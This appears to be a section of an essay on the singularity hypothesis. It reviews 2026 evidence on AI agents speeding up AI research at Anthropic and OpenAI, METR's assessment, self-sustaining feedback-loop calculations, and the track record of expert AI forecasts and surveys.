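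In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents ran an entire AI safety project on whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, for doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, to 100%, for matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents, which worked in parallel and shared their findings, reached 97% after 800 hours in total, using about $18,000 of computing power.

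Two people working ordinary hours for a week put in about 80 hours, so the agents had ten times as long. This somewhat weakens the comparison, though the agents' time was cheap at about $22 an hour. A more serious limit is that the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents designed all the experiments, but they always had a score that measured their progress.

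Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without that kind of guidance in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave the agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases is a small sample, and researchers may be overly critical when someone else answers their question. The study is still useful because it distinguishes carrying out research from producing results that experts in the subject accept.

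The AI Scientist, a system described by Lu and colleagues in *Nature* (2026), generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. The team submitted three papers written by the system to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. But the workshop accepted most submissions, people chose which three papers to submit, and the successful paper reported that an idea had not worked. Chan and colleagues call the system an early proof of concept. Passing peer review shows that a paper is competent, but most competent workshop papers do nothing to improve the next generation of AI.

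### What the companies report

According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude. It probably understates Claude's share a little, because the records have gaps and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code.

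Anthropic's claim about its AI research is harder to interpret. Campbell (2026) reported it in Engadget in September, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Chan and colleagues explain that "leading" means completing work autonomously with only high-level human supervision, and that the share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Any bias in favor of Claude would raise the figure, though that alone would hardly explain such a steep increase within five months. The measure also doesn't show how much the work improved the next model.

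OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Such a system can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is to build an AI researcher that can advance the field itself, with a target date of March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

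How companies use their computing power may be better evidence of how much they value AI agents than what they say. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips used for agents can't run experiments at the same time, so OpenAI must think the agents are very useful. But OpenAI did not publish the share itself, which could still be small if it started out tiny.

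### Why more code need not mean faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026.

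Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic had never considered the problem worth that much time, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's work.

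Writing code is also only part of research. Suppose it took up half of a project and now goes eight times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole project becomes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8 times as fast

The other half includes waiting for experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to do next. At Anthropic, engineers already can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated reviewer now also checks every change. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, so people still need to look for bugs. Its staff also have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

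Anthropic replies that progress rarely depends on brilliant ideas. Designs like the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make existing systems bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Claude is good at this kind of work. If the reply is right, the part of research that only people can do may be small, though it could still be a bottleneck.

### Has AI progress become faster?

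The best evidence on the overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR's researchers worked with Anthropic for 11 weeks. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and staffing, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees.

Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining a model's results on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though METR calls this estimate uncertain. METR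 thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The different ways of measuring the speed-up at Anthropic give very different numbers:

| What changed | Size of the gain | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8 times | Anthropic's records |
| Staff output with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI, March 2026 | 4 times | Median answer of 130 research staff |
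| Staff productivity with the best internal model, compared with no AI, October 2026 | About 12 times | Informal polls on the company's chat system |
| Yearly gain on the capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times | METR's analysis |

Only the bottom row measures how quickly the models are improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had similarly found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

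The figure of 1.9 is also far from certain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The tests mostly have clear answers, so models may be improving less at work that doesn't. According to Infobae, progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast.

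The result also depends on models that nobody outside the company can use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could also fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the scores of the newer internal models rule that out. This matters because a lucky discovery could explain one jump but not a lasting change in the rate of progress.

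Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, since Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment from the companies it examines, although they give it free use of their models. Members of METR's team disagreed about how to interpret what they saw.

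Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a document describing a new model's abilities and risks) found no sustained doubling of the pace, though Mowshowitz reports that it gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. All three estimates fall within METR's confidence interval, so they are more consistent than they appear. Anthropic's speed-up now looks likely to be well above 1, but METR's data can't establish that it has reached 2.

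METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

The technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical in a September 2026 essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Those results come from a different company and predate METR's assessment, so they don't directly contradict it, but they are a reason not to assume that what METR found at Anthropic is happening everywhere.

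### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

Even a doubled pace could be a one-off gain. Anthropic's staff and computing power have also been growing, and if they stopped growing, progress might settle at the new speed or slow down. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems are enough to keep progress in AI capabilities accelerating, without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training computation. This definition is weaker than their definition of an intelligence explosion, since the acceleration could end before anything became infinite. It also doesn't require AI to do all the research.

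They test for it by multiplying three quantities. The loop sustains itself if

(returns to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The efficiency of AI algorithms has tripled each year, and so has research effort. The returns to research are the ratio of the two growth rates, ln(3)/ln(3) = 1.
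2. Across past models, multiplying computing power by 2.72 (the mathematical constant e) goes with a rise of about 6.5 ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that equally large gains in algorithmic efficiency have the same effect.
3. The missing quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

At this threshold, a 2.72-fold improvement in algorithms raises the index by 6.5 points. That raises research effort 2.72-fold, which is just enough to make up for the next improvement being harder to find. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

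For the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues use the period between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no help at the start, as METR's first trial suggests, and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff estimated. The gain per point is then

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9%. Since this is less than 15%, they judge that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

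The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and it applies only to human labour. If labour makes up a third of research effort and computing power the rest, quadrupling labour productivity raises the total by only about 60%. That is 3% per point, which would leave the loop well short of the threshold.

An average over 16 points can also understate the recent gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those brought a gain of about 19%, or 6% after allowing for the share of labour. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the gain per point has probably been rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

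The threshold itself depends on how fast algorithms are improving, and their paper lists several estimates. If research effort still triples each year, the estimates imply:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What it covers | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (the figure they use) | The main stage of training | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages | 7% |

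At the bottom row's threshold, a gain of 9% would be enough. The calculation is therefore too uncertain to rule out a self-sustaining acceleration, though allowing for computing power makes one less likely. The true threshold could also be higher, because OpenAI's use of coding agents suggests that research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year, which would mean lower returns to research.

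Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the gain per ECI point, which measures AI research labour by the number of AI copies a company runs, adjusted for each copy's ability. Estimates from 2023 imply that a gain of one point has roughly the same effect as running 15% to 30% more copies. The effect on total research effort depends on the share of research spending that goes on running the copies. For the loop to sustain itself, that share would have to be about half at the upper estimate, while at the lower estimate even all research spending would barely be enough. No company publishes this share, so it is one of the figures Cunningham and colleagues most want to see.

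In October, staff at Anthropic gave a figure of about 12, three times the one used in this calculation. A gain of about tenfold over 16 points would have met the threshold. But the newest internal model probably scores more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so meeting the threshold would require a larger gain. METR also put very little weight on the polls. A trial that gave some researchers the newest model and others the previous one would be much better evidence.

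In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". His statement and the apparently opposite finding by Cunningham and colleagues could both be right. AI is clearly helping to build better AI, but this feedback loop can exist without being strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Amodei's statement is also less informative than it might seem, because people use "recursive self-improvement" so loosely.

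### How long could an acceleration last?

METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The singularity hypothesis also requires growth to continue for much longer than a year.

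Cunningham and colleagues describe how a real acceleration might be temporary, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process came to need no computing power, the total would fall by only half. Progress would speed up while AI was improving the first process, then slow again unless AI learned to improve the second. AI is likely to help more where checking an improvement takes few resources, as with the speed of a program, than where it takes many, as with a new design for large models.

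They also consider a version of Chalmers's correlation obstacle, in which AI progress accelerates in "narrow" abilities, such as optimizing algorithms, but not in the "broad" abilities that matter in most of the economy. But progress in narrow abilities could also improve broad ones. For example, an AI that optimizes algorithms might discover a way for models to keep learning while in use, which would help with almost any job.

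Revenue creates another feedback loop, because companies can spend what they earn from better models on more chips and data. This could keep progress accelerating even if software improvements alone could not. It would be slower, since companies have to build data centres, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

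### What this means for the track-record argument

AI systems can already help make systems better than themselves, even though none matches people at every intellectual task. Claude writes most of the code at a company whose models keep improving, and METR thinks Claude's help is probably the main reason the models are improving faster. This contradicts Chollet's broader view that an AI is just one more contributor and makes little difference to the pace of progress, but not the narrower claim that a human-level machine could not build an equal by itself.

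AI systems, like people, have not yet built an intelligence equal to a human's. CNA reports METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Agents reached 97% on Anthropic's safety problem with a score to guide them. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which had no such score, could do the work of a research project but could not convince people who knew the subject.

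Past failures by machines, however, are a poorer guide to the future than past failures by humans. Laplace's rule works only if the chance of success stays the same. Human brains have hardly changed since the 1950s, but the models of October 2026 are very different from those of March. By Anthropic's own count, the share of research that Claude leads rose from 1% to 26% over the spring and summer of 2026.

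Anthropic's agents also worked in parallel and shared what they found, which is how supporters of the copying argument expect artificial researchers to work. Their result is a small example of copies outperforming two people on a problem with a clear score. To refute the track-record argument outright, AI systems would have to design and train a model at least as capable as themselves, with people supplying only the computers, and no company has reported this.

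## Forecasts and surveys of experts

Nobody has yet observed a human-level machine trying to build a better one, so many people rely on what experts expect. Experts have been making AI forecasts with specific dates since the 1950s, and enough of those dates have passed to check how accurate the forecasts were.

### Dated predictions since 1957

In a November 1957 lecture, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and one would prove an important new theorem. In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do".

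Marvin Minsky, one of the organizers of the Dartmouth summer workshop, wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. It would then educate itself, reach genius level within months, and have incalculable powers a few months later. Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him, so the 1970 forecast shouldn't count for much against him.

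In his 1965 paper, Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge said in 1993 that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), expected human-level machines by 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

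| Forecast | Deadline | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Simon (1957): a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | The best program played like a club amateur |
| Simon (1965): machines can do any human work | 1985 | Expert systems did a few narrow office tasks |
| Minsky (1967): AI substantially solved | Mid-1990s | Computers were about to win at chess but couldn't hold an ordinary conversation |
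| Minsky (1970, disputed): average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | The best chess program still lost to a Scottish master |
| Good (1965): ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | Nobody had built one |
| Vinge (1993): the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | OpenAI had just released GPT-4 |
| Kurzweil (2005): human-level AI, then the singularity | 2029 and 2045 | Both dates are still ahead |

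Simon was right that computers would win at chess, but it took forty years instead of ten. Vinge's forecast is harder to score. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he gave his talk at a symposium on 30 and 31 March 1993, so his thirty years ended about two weeks after GPT-4 appeared. GPT-4 wasn't superhuman in general, but "technological means" is vague enough that a defender could say the necessary chips and methods already existed. His outer limit of 2030 hasn't passed.

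Kurzweil's longest-range forecasts cannot be checked yet, but many of his shorter-range ones can. The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to check 105 statements about 2019 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and they judged more than half of them plainly false. The book's forecasts for 2009 were more accurate, with about as many right as wrong.

Good and Vinge expected an intelligence explosion to follow soon after machines passed the human level. Their forecasting record is a reason to distrust confident predictions of when machines will pass that level, but it gives almost no evidence about what the machines would do next.

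### Sceptical forecasts that failed

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. Shortly after that match, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go, but one did so nineteen years later.

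More recent forecasts come with probabilities, which makes them easier to score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are people with an unusually accurate record on other subjects. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that standard in July 2025.

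A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better:

superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95

experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25. One bad miss doesn't prove that forecasters are too cautious, since events with a probability of 2.3% should happen about one time in 43. But there has been at least one similar case since. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time an expert would need. The median answer was 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview while the survey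 was still running, so progress expected to take eight months had mostly happened within three weeks.

Failed optimistic forecasts are also easier to find than failed sceptical ones. We can tell whether a forecast that something will happen by 1985 was wrong once that year ends, but a forecast that it will never happen can be proved wrong only if somebody does it. Many sceptics gave no date, so we can't compare their overall record fairly with Simon's.

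### Do experts predict better than other people?

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each date to a single year and compared how far ahead the predictions placed it.

Armstrong and Sotala found that more than a third of the predictions they studied put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever the decade. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before they themselves die. Their best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like old predictions that had already failed.

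Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, pointed out that the published data did not record who was an expert. The column they had used recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry, so an AI researcher who built a detailed model could be counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. When AI Impacts grouped the same people by occupation, those working on artificial general intelligence gave clearly earlier dates than other AI researchers.

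The finding about 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column. It suggests that many people chose a date a comfortable number of years away instead of calculating one. But the collection covers published predictions, and someone who expects AI in twenty years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in two hundred.

### Surveys about the explosion itself

Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking people who had not volunteered a view. Most ask when human-level AI will arrive, but a few also ask what would follow. Chollet's essay cites a survey in which 29% of AI researchers called an intelligence explosion likely or highly likely. AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, though the essay dates it to 2015. It contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied.

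AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full question, which had hardly changed from earlier versions. Respondents rated how likely a two-step argument was to be broadly correct. The first step is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. The second is that this loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

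| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

The top two rows add up to 29% in both rounds. Chollet used the figure to show how far the idea had spread, but about half of the respondents in each round thought the argument unlikely. Opinions barely changed over the seven years, even as language models grew from a curiosity into a major industry. But only 299 people answered this question in 2023, so a shift of a few percentage points would be hard to detect.

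The argument is about technological progress in general, so a respondent could expect AI research to become ten times as fast and still answer "unlikely", because new drugs need trials and new factories take years to build. Another could answer "quite likely" and still reject the singularity hypothesis, since technology could progress ten times as fast without machines becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

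In 2023 AI Impacts asked two other questions, each to a separate group of about 300 people. Both questions assumed that high-level machine intelligence already existed, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than human-level AI.

| What happens after high-level machine intelligence | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
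|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
| Machines become vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

The typical respondent therefore expected machines to far surpass people eventually, but not suddenly. This is close to Chalmers's version of the argument, which allows decades for each stage. But the second question is a poor test of Good's idea, because AI Impacts explained "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". A machine with ordinary human ability and very low running costs would qualify.

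Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report similar results from an older survey of 170 people, conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median estimate was a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and a 75% chance within thirty years. Among the 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI researchers, the medians were 5% and 50%. Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence made up 72 of the 170, so the overall result depends a good deal on which groups the survey included.

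### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers rather than using a questionnaire, which records answers but not the reasons for them. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

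Almost all of the 25 experts accepted that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. (The paper reports one dissenter in one passage and two in another.) This is in tension with the track-record argument, though someone can accept that AI can improve itself without taking a view on how far the improvement would go. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

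Researchers who agreed that the loop is possible disagreed about how fast it would run. Sixteen of those interviewed gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Limited computing power was the most common constraint, raised in 11 interviews, and five people mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought producing ideas would be easy but telling good ones from bad would be hard. Agents without a score to guide them have also struggled to do this.

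People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected fundamental obstacles. One former company researcher attributed the difference to people inside the companies having watched past objections fail. Some of the more sceptical participants said instead that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. But academics face pressure too. One PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

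The study is much better at showing why researchers disagree than at showing how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through recommendations or personal contacts. Others had written papers or attended workshops on self-improving AI, so they had probably taken the idea more seriously than most of their peers. Field alone sorted the themes in the transcripts, and Claude classified the positions shown in the paper's charts. Nobody checked how often a second person would sort the themes the same way.

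### Current dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence before 2042. In 2016 the corresponding date was 2061, so the wait until the 50% date had shrunk from 45 years to 18.

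AI Impacts also asks some respondents about the full automation of labour, when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Each date is the year by which the combined forecasts give a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. The dates for occupations should therefore be no later than the dates for tasks, but in the latest round they are 56 years later. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random in 2023, so a difference between the groups can't explain the gap. Many respondents probably gave a quick impression that depended on whether they pictured a list of tasks or a person's whole job, so a date of 2042 or 2098 shouldn't carry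 much weight by itself.

The direction of the changes is more informative. The dates in both columns moved earlier each time, which suggests that researchers had been underestimating progress. If they had already made full use of what they knew, new evidence should have moved their dates later about as often as earlier. However, a few years of unexpectedly fast progress could have caused all of these changes.

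The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a different threshold: a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In forecasts made between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

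Newspapers tend to report 2050 alone, but it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. The chance of agreement by 2050 is roughly

0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

Experts put three-quarters of the remaining probability before 2065, which gives a 60% chance by that year. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% around the late 2050s. This date is approximate because the median answers to two questions may not come from the same person.

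The panel is also forecasting what its own members will later believe. In an earlier round, the institute asked what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios for 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities. But a person who expects 20% of the panel to choose the fastest scenario may be almost certain that the scenario won't happen. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after readers pointed this out. In the 2026 question, the institute avoids the mistake by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

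Other forecasters expect much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, known for a scenario in which AI automates its own research in 2027, wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates had moved only slightly earlier. The title of its next update, listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), places the intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all". A few days later, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive the following year. Chan and colleagues are more cautious. According to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), they think an explosion has not begun but the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point.

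Part of this disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. In a survey of 103 researchers by the outlet Cybernews in October 2026, 26.2% thought that it already existed, while 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews described it as a system that helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue with little human intervention. People who count the help that Claude already gives may say that it exists, while others wait until humans play only a small part. Even if the sample were perfectly random, the true figure behind the 26.2% could easily be anywhere from 18% to 35%.

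### Who answers and what they have at stake

Most researchers who receive these surveys don't reply. In 2023 AI Impacts offered $50 to everyone who took part, but only 15% of those it reached responded. If 29% of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be right, the share among everyone contacted could in principle be anywhere from about 4%, if every non-respondent disagreed, to 89%, if they all agreed. The real bias from non-response is surely far smaller than that range allows, but getting many replies doesn't remove it.

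*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. AI Impacts found that authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as others, though seniority made little difference to how often people expected extremely bad outcomes. The 2024 survey probably includes too few people from the leading companies, who have seen the newest models, because those companies publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names.

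Researchers at AI companies know more, but they often own shares whose value depends on rapid progress. A safety researcher's funding may depend on the danger seeming close, and an academic who built a career on another method may not want language models to succeed. These incentives don't make a forecast wrong, and we can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed number of years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of its panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions. Incentives and inside knowledge might each explain part of the gap.

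Even an unbiased survey couldn't establish whether returns to research effort are above 1 or whether small experiments can replace large ones. Most respondents have never tried to measure either, and those who have tried disagree. A thousand researchers who form their opinions from the same few test results also provide much less evidence than a thousand separate measurements.

Forecasts with short deadlines are more useful because we can soon check them. For example, a panel could predict how much the next model will speed up a company's research, and METR could then measure the speedup. If a panel forecast well for a year or two, we would have reason to take its views on what follows human-level AI more seriously, although skill at predicting the next model may not carry over to a kind of machine that nobody has seen.
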